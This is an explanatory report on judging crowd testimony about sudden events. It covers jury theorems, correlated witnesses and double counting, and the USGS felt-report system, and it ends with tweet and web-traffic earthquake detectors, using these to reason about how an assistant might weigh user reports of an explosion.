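When explosions are rare, this isn't a good reason to believe a majority that reports one. On average, there is one explosion in 10,000 windows of a few minutes. A majority of fifteen people will probably notice it, but a majority will also wrongly report an explosion in about 11% of the other windows, which is over 1,100 false reports. When a majority reports an explosion, the chance that there was one is therefore about 0.08%. The theorem is about how often the group is right overall, and a group that always said no would be right more often than this one.

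Condorcet's other assumption, independence, fails more often than people expect. Voters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, assumptions or conditions such as noise. The Stanford entry calls these common causes and describes a dilemma. If we hold the common causes fixed, the remaining errors may well be independent, but then most people will be wrong in some circumstances. For example, people who report explosions may usually be right, but nearly all of them may be wrong on a night when a neighboring town has fireworks. On such a night, a bigger crowd makes a wrong majority more likely.

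*A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2002) replaces the independence assumption with one in which the truth produces a single body of evidence and every juror votes on the basis of it. Jurors may interpret the evidence differently or miss parts of it, but none has any other information. Each juror is more likely than not to reach the best possible interpretation of the evidence. As the jury grows, the probability that the majority agrees with that interpretation approaches certainty, so the majority's chance of being right levels off at the chance that the evidence was not misleading.

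Dietrich and List illustrate misleading evidence with a hair that the wind carries from an innocent person to a crime scene. The best interpretation of the hair is wrong, and adding a thousand jurors would not change that. In the 2004 version, they add that even an arbitrarily large jury may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt if the standard is strict enough.

The same limit applies to people who tell an assistant about an explosion after watching one video. Suppose that every real explosion produces a convincing video, and that a convincing false one circulates in one of every 1,000 ordinary windows. Then the video, even if interpreted perfectly, multiplies the odds of an explosion by only 1,000, which raises the probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 9%. Reports from fifteen viewers, or fifteen million, cannot raise it further. An assistant would do better to look for someone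 who was at the scene and has not seen the video.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved, under weaker assumptions, that large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups". The same seems true of user reports. More reports usually help, up to a limit that depends on what the reporters have in common.

### When agreement should persuade

When witnesses agree, their reports can make each witness more believable as well as the event. After one person sends a report with a ratio of 100, the chance of an explosion is only 1%, so that person is probably mistaken. If two more people independently send the same report, the first person is probably right. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensic science, shows the same effect with witnesses who report the color of balls drawn from a box. There, agreement raises the belief in each witness, and a later witness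 who disagrees lowers it again.

Bara notes that philosophers used probability theory in 2002 to study when agreement of this kind, among witnesses or repeated instrument readings, is real corroboration (Erik Olsson; Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann). One condition, which is easy to check for the explosion, is that each report must be evidence on its own. If people say yes just as often on quiet evenings as after explosions, each report has a likelihood ratio of one, and multiplying fifteen of them still gives one. Their agreement is then no evidence of an explosion, however independent they are.

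It is less obvious whether the reports must come from different people. The weak reports could come from people who each have a 30% chance of being reliable and otherwise guess. A reliable person always answers correctly, and a guesser is equally likely to say yes or no. The chance of a yes is then the same as before, 65% if the event happened and 35% if it didn't, so fifteen yeses from fifteen separate people again give a 52% probability that it happened.

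Now suppose all fifteen yeses come from one person, who is either reliable every time or tosses a new coin every time. The probability of an explosion is then slightly higher, at about 58%. Someone tossing coins would almost never get fifteen yeses in a row, so the consistency is evidence that this person is reliable.

But if an unreliable person always says yes, fifteen messages give exactly as much evidence as one, and the probability stays near 0.01%. An assistant that counts messages can't distinguish the two cases, which differ only in how an unreliable source behaves. Someone who is joking or mistaken about an explosion will usually repeat the same story rather than answer at random, so repeated reports from one user should normally count for very little.

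Agreement can also be too perfect. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) calculated this for police line-ups in *Too good to be true*. In a line-up, a witness tries to pick out the person they saw commit a crime. Based on earlier experiments, they assumed that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They then added a small chance that the line-up is biased, perhaps because the suspect looks conspicuous. In a biased line-up, each witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not.

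If one line-up in a hundred is biased and the suspect starts with a 50% chance of being guilty, the probability of guilt never reaches 95%, however many witnesses unanimously identify the suspect. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the probability peaks at five witnesses, and ten who all agree are weaker evidence of guilt than three. Real witnesses make mistakes, so when many of them all agree, that suggests something other than guilt is the reason. Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which a defendant went free if the judges unanimously condemned him to death.

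The same effect can undermine the fifteen weak reports. After a real explosion, 35% of people would say no, so fifteen people would all say yes only about once in 640 times. Suppose there is a 1% chance that something else, such as a popular post, is making 90% of people say yes whether or not there was an explosion. The probability of an explosion then peaks at about 0.11% after six unanimous yeses and falls below 0.02% after fifteen, slightly lower than after one.

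This effect applies only when we know how many people could have disagreed and when real witnesses often miss the event. Forty messages about an explosion don't show unanimity, because people who noticed nothing had no reason to write. And if an explosion shakes a building hard enough, everyone inside will notice it, so forty yeses from forty residents are what we would expect.

Gunn and colleagues also assume that a biased line-up contains no information about guilt. If it contains a little, certainty first falls and then slowly rises again as more witnesses agree. In the explosion case, if people who have read the post are still slightly more likely to say yes when they also heard a bang, enough reports could eventually settle the question, but it would take far more than the simple multiplication suggests.

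### How people handle repeated information

People often fail to make these corrections, even when they know exactly how the information overlaps. Enke and Zimmermann (2013) tested this in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* by paying people to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers each produced an independent estimate. In one round, these were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75.

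One group saw these four numbers. The other group saw the first computer's 12, plus three reports that each averaged the 12 with one of the other estimates, which gave 10.5, 11 and 6. Participants knew about the averaging and could undo it by doubling each report and subtracting 12, which would give them the same information as the first group. If they instead averaged the four numbers on the screen, they would get 9.88, because the 12 counts several times.

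The median answer was 7.95 in the first group and 9.2 in the second. In all ten rounds, the second group's median erred in the direction expected from double counting, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant in nine. The true number in this round happened to be 10, so double counting brought people closer to it by luck. Double counting exaggerates whatever the shared source said, so it would have made the answers worse if that source had been too low.

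In the online appendix to the later, published version, Enke and Zimmermann score each person from 0, for someone who corrects fully for the overlap, to 1, for someone who ignores it. The median score was 0.68 among people with overlapping reports and 0.05 among those with independent ones. Tripling the payment only lowered the median for overlapping reports to 0.65. When participants saw the overlapping reports and then traded in a market for assets each worth the true number, prices still rose too high or fell too low depending on the first computer's estimate.

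In another part of the 2013 study, participants read two newspaper articles about forecasts of German economic growth. The forecasts overlapped, and participants again gave the shared information too much weight. Something similar happens in a breaking event when several outlets repeat one agency's report and readers take each article as further confirmation.

People seem able to do the arithmetic, since the median score fell to 0.00 in a simpler version of the task with fewer reports to untangle. Enke and Zimmermann (2019) attribute the error largely to complexity, and found that directing people's attention to the overlap had large effects on their answers. An assistant that tells a user "three news sites report an explosion" invites the mistake if all three rely on one post. Adding "all citing the same post" gives the user a much better chance of avoiding it.

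## Why have earthquake felt reports proved reliable?

For more than two decades, the US Geological Survey (USGS) has collected felt reports from the public through its "Did You Feel It?" website. A felt report is a person's answers to a questionnaire about the shaking they noticed during an earthquake. Respondents need no training and offer no proof that they felt anything, yet seismologists routinely use the results. *The Intensity Gap* (Knodel, Wald and colleagues, 2025) puts the total so far at more than eight million reports.

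The reports arrive quickly. On November 28, 2026, a magnitude 5.0 earthquake struck off Manhattan Beach, near Los Angeles. The first person finished the felt-report questionnaire 91 seconds after the earthquake began, according to GeekRadar's *California’s magnitude 5 quake drew 10,000 shaking reports in under 12 minutes* (2026). People had submitted 2,520 reports after five minutes and eventually submitted about 26,900.

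A magnitude 5.8 earthquake in Virginia in 2011 drew more than 146,000 reports, the record when *USGS “Did You Feel It?”* (Quitoriano and Wald, 2020) reviewed the system's first 20 years. A magnitude 4.8 earthquake in New Jersey in April 2024 has since drawn more than 180,000, the most for any earthquake, according to *Preliminary observations of the April 5th, 2024, Mw4.8 New Jersey earthquake* (Boyd, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024). It was weaker than the Virginia earthquake but struck about 65 km from New York City. Because the number of reports is a poor guide to an earthquake's strength, the system relies on the content of the reports instead.

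### From answers to an intensity

The system estimates intensity, which is how strongly the ground shook at a particular place, on a scale that starts at 1 (not felt) and reaches 10 (extreme). Magnitude is a single number for the size of the earthquake at its source. Someone standing in a kitchen can't judge the magnitude, but they know whether plates fell off the shelf, and the questionnaire asks about things of that kind. USGS lists eight questions that count toward the intensity:

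| Question | Possible score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Did you feel it? | 0 to 1 | 5 |
| How strong was the shaking? | 0 to 5 | 1 |
| How did you react? | 0 to 5 | 1 |
| Was it hard to stand or walk? | 0 to 1 | 2 |
| Did objects rattle, topple or fall off shelves? | 0 to 1 | 5 |
| Did pictures on the wall move? | 0 to 1 | 2 |
| Did furniture slide or topple? | 0 to 1 | 3 |
| Was there damage to the building? | 0 to 3 | 5 |

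The software works out where each person was, usually to the street address, and groups the reports into square blocks. One map uses blocks 1 km wide to show differences within a city. Another uses blocks 10 km wide to gather enough reports in places where few people live. The software leaves reports that give only a town name off these maps, because they could belong to any of several blocks.

Within each block, the software averages the answers to each question separately, ignoring anyone who skipped that question. It multiplies each average by the question's weight and adds up the results to get a sum, S. The block's intensity is

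3.40 × ln(S) − 4.38

where ln is the natural logarithm. Seismologists chose the constants so that the results would match, on average, the intensities that experts used to assign by hand from postal questionnaires and site visits.

The software averages each question over only the people who answered it, so one extra answer can change a small block's intensity a lot. Suppose five people in a block felt an earthquake, and each scores 1 for the strength of the shaking and 1 for their reaction. They answer no to the questions about standing, objects, furniture and damage, and skip the one about pictures because they have none. S is then 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, and the intensity is 2.2. A sixth person gives the same answers but also reports that a picture moved. The block's average for the picture question is now 1, and because that question has a weight of 2, S rises to 9 and the intensity to 3.1.

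If the first five people had instead said their pictures stayed still, the sixth answer would have raised the average only to one-sixth and the intensity to 2.4. In a block with hundreds of reports, each question will have many answers, so one more makes almost no difference.

The software then compares each block's intensity with the value expected from the earthquake's magnitude and the block's distance from the epicenter (the point on the surface above where the earthquake started). It discards any block that differs from that value by more than 3 units. This limit removes gross errors but allows a good deal of exaggeration. One unit corresponds to roughly a doubling of the peak ground motion, so a block passes even if its reports imply about eight times the expected motion.

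### Agreement with seismometers

The best evidence for the method comes from comparing its results with each other and with instruments. *USGS “Did You Feel It?” Internet-based macroseismic intensity maps* (Wald, Quitoriano and colleagues, 2011) describes an analysis of California reports that estimated how much a place's intensity would vary if different people had responded. With ten reports, the standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, was about 0.25 intensity units, and with more reports it fell below 0.10. A quarter of a unit is a difference of about 20% in ground motion, which is precise for an estimate based on reports from ten untrained people.

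That analysis could not detect an error that all the reporters share, because it repeatedly drew random samples from the same reports and every sample would have contained the error. Comparing the reports with seismometer readings can reveal such an error. Wald and colleagues found that maps made from felt reports generally agree with maps made only from seismometer readings in places that have plenty of both, such as California.

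The two maps agree partly because the USGS also uses felt reports to calibrate the equations that convert ground motion into intensity. This calibration sets the general level of intensity, but it would not by itself make the maps agree about which towns shook hardest in a given earthquake.

Atkinson and Wald (2007), in *"Did you feel it?" Intensity data*, wrote that the reports "make up in quantity what they may lack in scientific quality". Quantity can compensate because most of the errors come from individual circumstances, such as being on the tenth floor, walking outside or living in a flimsy building. Such circumstances can change a report by around 0.6 units, according to research that Quitoriano and Wald cite. The system doesn't correct for them, and relies on enough people responding for the differences to average out. In the terms used for the explosion, the correlation between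 people's errors is low, so the effective number of reports keeps growing as more people respond.

Felt reports are less reliable for the most violent shaking. At intensities of about 8 and above, the scale mainly describes structural damage to buildings, which most people lack the engineering knowledge to assess.

### Earthquakes that the network missed

Felt reports have also revealed earthquakes that seismometers did not detect automatically, mostly in parts of the United States with few stations. By 2011 the system alerted analysts whenever more than 20 reports that matched no known earthquake came from one region within five minutes. Wald and colleagues wrote that such a rate was almost inevitably due to an earthquake. A fixed threshold can work here because hardly anyone reports shaking when there has been none.

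Quitoriano and Wald later developed a method that estimates an earthquake's location and magnitude from the first reports. It is most useful for earthquakes below magnitude 3.5 near small towns. The software tries each point on a grid as the epicenter and calculates the magnitude that would best explain the reported intensities, given how shaking weakens with distance. It then picks the point and magnitude with the best fit.

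For example, if people in one town report an intensity of 4 and people in towns 20 km to either side report barely noticing anything, a small earthquake near the first town would explain the reports well. A large, distant earthquake would not, because it would have shaken all three towns about equally.

If the reports narrow the estimate enough, it goes to analysts at the National Earthquake Information Center. The first report usually comes within a minute or two of the shaking, so the analysts know which part of the seismometer recordings to examine. They can then confirm the earthquake from a signal too faint for the automatic system to pick out.

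The same questionnaire helps to identify other causes of shaking. Because it asks people what they noticed, they can supply evidence about the cause even when they mistake a boom for an earthquake, as many did with the meteor over New England. Wald and colleagues list several signs of a sonic boom: people over a broad area report weak shaking at the same time, nearly all of them mention rattling windows, and seismometers show no earthquake large enough to explain it. When a space shuttle passed over Los Angeles on its way down, the reports were good enough to map its path.

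### False reports and ShakeMap

Some people file false reports. Wald and colleagues found that the damage questions attract the most, often from people who tick every kind of damage at once. The software sets aside these invalid reports, along with contradictory ones, such as those from people who claim they felt nothing but were frightened. It also handles honest mistakes, like a mistyped postal code that places someone hundreds of kilometers away. If a person files twice, it keeps the later report, because people often resubmit to correct an error.

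People tend to submit prank reports when there has been no earthquake. After a real earthquake, genuine reports vastly outnumber pranks, and Wald and colleagues concluded that even subtle pranks have little effect. Nine years later, Quitoriano and Wald still knew of few false entries during significant earthquakes, and said that a few random ones occasionally appear in quiet times.

They also noted that someone might manipulate the intensities for ulterior motives, and referred readers to the 2011 paper. That paper lists three defenses: the automatic filters, the large number of genuine reports, and analysts who can flag suspicious entries by hand. It describes individual mischief and mistakes but no organized campaign.

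This is good evidence that pranksters do little harm, but weaker evidence that a careful group would also do little harm, because the operators can count only the false reports they recognize. Such a group could choose a thinly populated block, give consistent answers, and claim shaking 2 units stronger than expected, which would pass the filter. Perhaps nobody has tried this, since they would gain little by making an earthquake look slightly stronger in one small area.

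The timing of the pranks matters more for an assistant than for the USGS, which can check a few odd reports in quiet times against its seismometers. Genuine reports outnumber false ones only if the event happened, and an assistant with forty reports of an explosion is still trying to find out whether it did.

The agency takes further precautions when it uses felt reports in ShakeMap, its map of estimated shaking, which feeds into its estimates of earthquake losses. ShakeMap combines seismometer readings with felt reports and gives less weight to more uncertain values, such as those from blocks with few reports. In the simplest version of this kind of weighting, a value with twice the standard deviation gets a quarter of the weight. ShakeMap's calculation is more elaborate, but it also limits how much a handful of people can change the map.

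ShakeMap also includes layers computed without felt reports. False reports that got past the filters would not affect these layers, so anyone could compare the two versions to see how much difference the reports had made. An assistant could take the same precaution by working out what it would say about an event without user testimony and keeping that answer beside the one that includes it.

### What silence is worth

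People who feel nothing rarely report it. Fewer than 3% of responses are "not felt" reports, according to Quitoriano and Wald, and the USGS seismologist John Boatwright has put the figure below 1%. Most maps therefore have blank areas, which could mean that nobody felt the earthquake there, nobody lives there, or nobody there knew about the website.

Boatwright and Eleyne Phillips argued that in California an area without reports usually had no noticeable shaking, because so many people there use the "Did You Feel It" site. PreventionWeb's *Non-reporting "Did You Feel It" areas can improve intensity maps* describes their test of this on two earthquakes, of magnitude 4.5 and 5.6. Reports came from every postal code near the epicenters, from some between 80 and 180 km away, and from few farther out. This is the pattern one would expect if a lack of reports meant weak or no shaking. Including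 the areas without reports gave a clearer picture of where people had felt the earthquakes, and Boatwright said the resulting maps closely resembled those earlier seismologists had published for the same areas.

A lack of reports is harder to interpret in places where fewer people would have reported anyway. Knodel and colleagues compared 151 countries and found that language and broadband access significantly affected the response rate, in addition to the strength of the shaking. Publicity can also affect the response rate. After a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Chiba, Japan, in 2021, a local resident's tweet urging people to fill in the questionnaire was largely responsible for bringing in more than 17,000 visitors from the region.

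There may also be no reports from the area with the worst damage. Wald and colleagues warned that power cuts, broken networks and more urgent concerns would keep people there from reporting. An assistant that took a lack of messages from a neighborhood as a sign of safety could be wrong about the people who most need help.

However, when nobody in a populated area with working phones reports shaking, an earthquake alert may be false. A USGS team that monitored tweets told Twitter that a lack of tweets from a populated area where an earthquake had been reported was a good sign that no earthquake had happened.

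### When the instruments were wrong

On the morning of December 4, 2025, ShakeAlert, the USGS early-warning system for the West Coast, issued an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, although no earthquake had occurred. Phones as far away as the San Francisco area displayed instructions to drop, cover and hold on.

An automatic summary from ShakeAlert (2025) shows that the system used five stations, none of them within 100 km of the supposed epicenter. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) gives a preliminary explanation. Three of the stations produced false readings because communications between Reno and the processing centers malfunctioned. A fourth had a faulty seismometer, and the fifth picked up local noise in a city. The software's safeguards against such signals were insufficient.

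Five instruments appeared to agree, but three of the readings had a common cause, so at most three were independent.

The first official explanation was also partly wrong. KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’* reported that, on the day of the alert, officials said at least four stations had detected ground motion. At least one television station had already covered the earthquake as news. An assistant searching then could have found an official alert and a news report, both based on the same five readings.

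People near the supposed epicenter were more accurate than the automated alert. Several police agencies there reported no shaking, according to Coast FM's *'Drop and cover' earthquake alert turns out to be false alarm* (2025). ShakeAlert had predicted moderate shaking in Carson City and light shaking in Reno, so a real earthquake of that size should have produced many felt reports within minutes. Their absence could not have prevented the alert, because an early warning has to go out before most people feel anything. KFI AM 640's *USGS Shares False Report On 5.9-Magnitude Earthquake In US* (2025) reported that the USGS canceled the alert quickly and had removed the earthquake's web page by 8:20 a.m., less than 15 minutes after the alert.

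ShakeAlert rarely fails this way. The team behind MyShake, an app that delivers its warnings, has counted more than 170 real alerts since 2019. ShakeAlert's operations lead said this was the first completely false alert of its kind.

Other warning systems have made mistakes since. In August 2026, phones across Cuba sounded an earthquake alert although the national seismic network had detected nothing. The cause was probably an error in Android's automatic system (Ortiz, 2026, *Why Did a Seismic Alert Ring in Cuba Without an Earthquake Occurring?*). Six days later, a Chinese network announced a magnitude 7.7 earthquake five seconds after a magnitude 4.7 one began. Two seconds later, its estimate had dropped to 3.7 (Global Times, 2026, *False alarm*).

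USGS's *Why do some earthquakes disappear from the map/list?* explains why the agency sometimes publishes false earthquake reports. Publishing faster makes errors more likely, but the agency has found that stricter standards hold back reports of real earthquakes. It tolerates some false reports and deletes them as soon as seismologists notice them, although it says reposts on social media make them hard to retract completely.

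### Which conditions hold for other events

Felt reports work well because a physical model predicts how strong the shaking should be at each distance, and the reporters' locations are known. The questions are structured, researchers can check the answers against seismometer readings, and few people have a reason to lie. Users will also tell an assistant about shootings, riots and outages, which meet only some of these conditions.

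| Condition | Shooting | Riot | Power or internet outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A physical model of what people should notice | Partly: gunfire gets fainter with distance, but buildings block and reflect it | No | Partly: the layout of the network determines who loses service |
| Known geography | Partly: witnesses may have fled before they write | Partly: crowds move | Usually: an address and a provider are enough |
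| Structured questions | Possible | Possible, if they avoid the word "riot" | Easy |
| Instruments | In some places, cameras or sound sensors | Cameras, which show only part of the scene | The operator's own monitoring |
| Little motive to lie | Often not | Often not | Mostly |

Shootings differ from earthquakes mainly in who reports them. Almost everyone near a strong earthquake feels it, so most early reports are firsthand. A shooting may have a few dozen witnesses, while thousands of people hear about it within the hour. Secondhand reports can easily outnumber those from witnesses, and they repeat the same few claims, so their errors are highly correlated even if everyone is honest. A distance filter like the one for earthquakes could reject a report of hearing the shots from 30 km away, but not a report from someone two streets away who heard a car backfire.

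A riot is harder still, because people looking at the same street can disagree about whether they are seeing a riot or a protest, and averaging their answers would not measure anything. Many of them also have political reasons to exaggerate or play down the event. The most useful practice to borrow from the earthquake questionnaire is asking about particular effects. An assistant could ask whether a street is blocked, whether something is burning, and whether the user can see it from where they are. The answers could still be false, but they would be easier to compare with each other and with video.

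Outages are the events most like earthquakes. Many people notice them directly and at once and can answer simple questions about them, and few have much to gain by inventing one. A blown fuse may explain why one house has no power, but it is a poor explanation if every house on the same line has lost it. The main problem is that an outage can stop the people it affects from reporting it until their connection returns, so the first reports may come from the edge of the affected area or from people who still have mobile service. The operator's monitoring data could fill the gap, but the operator may be slow to publish it or have an interest in making the failure look small. Users' reports may then be the best public evidence for a while.

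## How well have tweets and web traffic detected earthquakes?

Felt reports depend on people filling in a questionnaire. Far more people react to shaking by posting a few words about it or going online to find out what it was. Seismologists have built detectors that look for sudden surges in these posts and in web traffic, and these detectors come closest to what an assistant would need to notice forty people mentioning an explosion. Like most of an assistant's users, the people posting or looking online are not trying to report anything to an agency.

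### Counting one word

*Twitter earthquake detection* (Earle, Bowden and Guy, 2011) describes a USGS detector that uses only tweets. It collects tweets containing "earthquake" or one of four foreign equivalents, such as the Indonesian "gempa", and then tries to keep only firsthand accounts. It drops any tweet with a web link, "RT" (which marks a repost) or "@" (which people put before the name of someone they are answering), because such tweets often come from people commenting on an earthquake from far away.

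This is a crude test of where a report came from. It excludes a witness who asks a friend by name whether she felt the earthquake too, but still counts someone who heard about it on the radio and wrote about it in their own words.

The detector then calculates

C(t) = STA / (m × LTA + b)

STA, the short-term average, is the number of tweets in the last minute. LTA, the long-term average, is the average number per minute over the hour before that. The constants m and b set the sensitivity, and the detector triggers when C(t) exceeds 1. Seismologists use the same kind of comparison to find where a wave arrives in a seismometer's recording.

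With m = 4 and b = 10, the detector triggers at 10 tweets a minute if there were none in the past hour. If people were already sending 5 a minute, the threshold rises to 4 × 5 + 10 = 30. The higher threshold guards against false triggers on days when people use the word "earthquake" for other reasons. Earle and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an ice cream chain's offer on an "earthquake" sundae.

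The same settings would detect the forty explosion messages in a city where users normally send one such message every twelve minutes. The threshold there is about 10.3 messages a minute, and forty messages in three minutes is about 13 a minute. On a New Year's Eve with five explosion messages a minute, the threshold would be 30 a minute, so the forty would not trigger a detection.

### Why news rises more slowly than shaking

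Shaking reaches everyone in a town within seconds, so witnesses all have a reason to tweet at the same moment. The rate of tweets about news climbs more gradually, because outlets publish it and readers come across it at different times, and the climb itself raises the detection threshold.

Suppose news of a distant earthquake makes the rate grow steadily from zero to 60 tweets a minute over an hour. With m = 4 and b = 10, the detector never triggers, because the hourly average also rises and keeps the threshold above the tweet rate. If witnesses instead push the rate suddenly from zero to 30 tweets a minute, the detector triggers after about 20 seconds.

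Tweets about the 2009 Samoa earthquake increased slowly. Earle and colleagues collected no immediate tweets from Samoan communities, and most of the tweets they did collect referred to news reports. Their detector did not trigger, which was what they wanted, since they were not looking for events already in the news. However, it also would not have triggered if there had been no news and nobody in Samoa had tweeted.

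The detector distinguishes fast surges from slow ones, so a news story that spreads fast enough will also trigger it. If the tweet rate grows by two tweets a minute every minute, twice as fast as in the example, the detector triggers after six or seven minutes.

### Results at three settings

Earle and colleagues ran the detector on tweets they had saved in 2009. Their abstract gives the period as five months, but the data section gives August to the end of November, which is four months.

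A trigger counted as verified if the tweets read like reactions to shaking and a seismic catalog listed an earthquake that people in the area could have felt. It counted as possible if the tweets read like reactions to shaking and clustered in place and time, but no catalog listed an earthquake, since seismic networks miss some earthquakes. It counted as false if the tweets were clearly about something else.

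| Setting | Triggers from silence at | Triggers from a background of 5 at | Verified | Possible | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive (m = 2, b = 5) | 5 a minute | 15 a minute | 61 | 10 | 75 |
| Moderate (m = 4, b = 10) | 10 a minute | 30 a minute | 48 | 3 | 2 |
| Conservative (m = 19, b = 9) | 9 a minute | 104 a minute | 18 | 1 | 0 |

The moderate setting detects 30 more verified earthquakes than the conservative one, with two more false triggers. The sensitive setting adds only 13 more earthquakes but 73 more false triggers, which suggests that past some point, extra sensitivity mostly adds false triggers.

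Both false triggers at the moderate setting happened in California. One came from the Great California ShakeOut, an earthquake drill that led many people to tweet the word "earthquake" on the same day. The other came from the sonic boom of a landing space shuttle. Many of the tweets about the boom were from people saying it was *not* an earthquake, and one person had even warned others about the noise beforehand. A program that counts a keyword treats these denials as reports. Earle and colleagues noted that computers had difficulty interpreting such sentences, but a current language model could easily sort the denials from the reports.

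The moderate setting detected 48 of the 5,175 earthquakes in the catalog for the period, or fewer than 1%. A low share is expected because most earthquakes are too weak or too remote for anyone to feel. The detected ones had a median magnitude of 4.6 and occurred near cities. More earthquakes drew felt reports than set off the tweet detector, but 11 of the 48 drew no felt reports, so each method found earthquakes that the other missed.

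The detector's main advantage was speed. About three-quarters of the detections came within two minutes of the earthquake, while the USGS took between two and 20 minutes to publish a location and magnitude, depending on how many instruments the region had.

### The detector in daily use

Earle and colleagues chose the settings using the same tweets they used to measure the results, and acknowledged that separate data would give a better assessment. At the moderate setting, 2 of 53 triggers were false, or about 4%. If the three triggers for "possible" earthquakes were also false, the rate would be about 9%.

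*Feasibility of Twitter Based Earthquake Characterization From Analysis of 32 Million Tweets* (Earle, Guy and colleagues, 2014) reported a false detection rate of 9% for the real-time version after more than two years of operation. The system detected two or three felt earthquakes a day, most of them between 20 and 120 seconds after they began. It sent alerts only to staff, along with sample tweets. At these rates there would be a false alert about every four days, which is tolerable for a seismologist who can check the instruments but much less so for an assistant that alerts the public.

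A later detector from Chile, which Maldonado, Guzman and Poblete describe in *A Lightweight and Real-Time Worldwide Earthquake Detection and Monitoring System*, did better by adapting its threshold. It compared the logarithm of the current rate of earthquake messages with the logarithms of all earlier rates, and triggered when the current value was far enough above their average, relative to their usual spread. Over nine months of 2016, it detected 85% of the earthquakes of magnitude 4 and above that people felt, and 99% of its detections were correct. It detected 15% of smaller earthquakes, most of which people did not feel.

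### Treating Twitter users as sensors in Japan

Earle's detector counts tweets without interpreting them. *Earthquake Shakes Twitter Users* (Sakaki, Okazaki and Matsuo, 2010) describes a Japanese system that first classifies each tweet. It has to accept "Now it is shaking" and reject tweets about an earthquake conference, yesterday's earthquake or someone shaking hands with the boss. The researchers trained a support vector machine, a standard program for sorting items into two classes, with 597 tweets that reported an earthquake in progress.

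Among tweets containing "earthquake", the classifier accepted 87.5% of the genuine reports, and about 64% of the tweets it accepted were genuine. It achieved this using only the number of words and the position of the keyword, and adding information about the other words did not help. Sakaki and colleagues suggested that people who have just been frightened write very short tweets.

The system then needs to decide how many accepted tweets are enough. If each has a 35% chance of being false and the errors are independent, the chance that all n of them are false is 0.35ⁿ, so the system takes the probability of an earthquake to be

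1 − 0.35ⁿ

The system calculates the probability of an earthquake as 65% after one tweet, 88% after two and 96% after three. It raises the alarm above 95%, so three tweets are enough. An earthquake under the sea between Kyushu and Shikoku drew only three tweets in ten minutes, and the system sent its warning e-mail 34 seconds after the earthquake began.

The formula leaves out how often false tweets arrive. The system accepted 6,291 tweets in a month, and if 35% were false, that is about three false tweets an hour. At that rate, three in an hour would be normal but three in one minute would be rare, so the calculation can work only over short periods. It also works only if each tweet's chance of being false is independent of the others.

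Sakaki and colleagues checked for copying, which few builders of such systems can do. If one user followed another and tweeted about an event soon after the other had, they counted this as information passing between the two. Very little information passed this way during earthquakes and typhoons, but a great deal did when a new Nintendo game came out. This supports treating earthquake tweets as separate observations, but shows that doing the same for a product launch on the same network would fail. The check cannot detect common causes outside Twitter, such as a television program that both people watched. An assistant looking at private conversations could not run this check because it would not have a list of who follows whom.

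Over two months in 2009, the system detected 24 of the 25 earthquakes that reached level 3 on Japan's intensity scale, which most people indoors can feel. It detected 70 of the 78 that reached level 2. The table with these results does not count false alarms, so the 96% detection rate for level 3 does not show how often the system reported earthquakes that had not happened.

The e-mails for ten earthquakes went out 19 to 95 seconds after the shaking started, while the official announcement on television took six minutes on average. The comparison does not include Japan's automatic early-warning service, which uses instruments to detect the first seismic waves.

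To estimate an earthquake's location, the system scatters many guesses over the map, gives more weight to those near the tweets, and adjusts for where Twitter users live. It then draws new guesses around the better ones and repeats. Over 25 earthquakes, the average error was 3.01 degrees of latitude and longitude, or roughly 300 km. Simply averaging the tweets' positions gave an average error of 3.62 degrees. Errors were mostly larger for earthquakes under the sea or in thinly populated areas, where no witnesses were close to the center.

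### Visitors who say nothing

The European-Mediterranean Seismological Centre (EMSC), which publishes earthquake information for the public, has used visits to its own website to detect earthquakes. People who feel shaking rush to the site to find out what happened. Bossu, Gilles and colleagues (2011) explain the method in *Flash sourcing, or rapid detection and characterization of earthquake effects*.

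The software counts internet addresses that were active on the site in the last minute but not in the previous half hour. It ignores robots and seismological institutes. It also ignores anyone who arrived through a link on another website, because a popular forum could send many people who hadn't felt an earthquake. It triggers when the count is more than 40 above the average of the previous 30 minutes.

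Between January 2009 and May 2011, the system detected 63 earthquakes, with a median delay of 88 seconds. It also triggered falsely twice, when television programs in Romania and Spain mentioned the site. Most of the people who then visited were new to the site, so many searched for it. Google supplied 70% of the traffic in the Romanian case and about 50% in the Spanish one, compared with under 30% after real earthquakes. A high share of traffic from Google was therefore a clue that something other than an earthquake had caused the surge.

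The detector depends heavily on how well people know the site. A magnitude 5.4 earthquake at Kraljevo, Serbia, took 250 seconds to trigger it, but a magnitude 4.4 aftershock the next day took only 80, probably because local people had since learned of the site. Only one of the 63 earthquakes was outside Europe and the Mediterranean region.

These visitors don't state that an earthquake happened, and fewer than 1% of the witnesses who come to the site complete its questionnaire. A system that relied on statements would miss nearly all of the evidence. The same could be true of an assistant, because its users may be more likely to ask "was that an explosion?" than to report one.

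A sudden drop in visitors can also be informative. When a power failure hit Chile in March 2010, the number of people from Santiago using EMSC's site immediately fell from 147 to 101. This 31% drop was close to the 27% of the city's population living in the affected districts, although Bossu and colleagues warn that the match could be a coincidence.

In April 2011 EMSC began to publish these detections in two tweets. The first was automatic and named only the regions where people appeared to have felt an earthquake, which was all the traffic could support. It usually went out about two minutes before any location was available. The second gave the magnitude and time after instruments had located the earthquake.

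### Using a surge to start a search

EMSC later added two more detectors. One counts how many people open its LastQuake phone app, and could react in as little as 20 seconds, according to *Smartphone App Earthquake Detections* (Bossu, Steed and colleagues, 2019). The other is the USGS tweet detector, which by then counted tweets of fewer than seven words containing "earthquake" in any of 59 languages.

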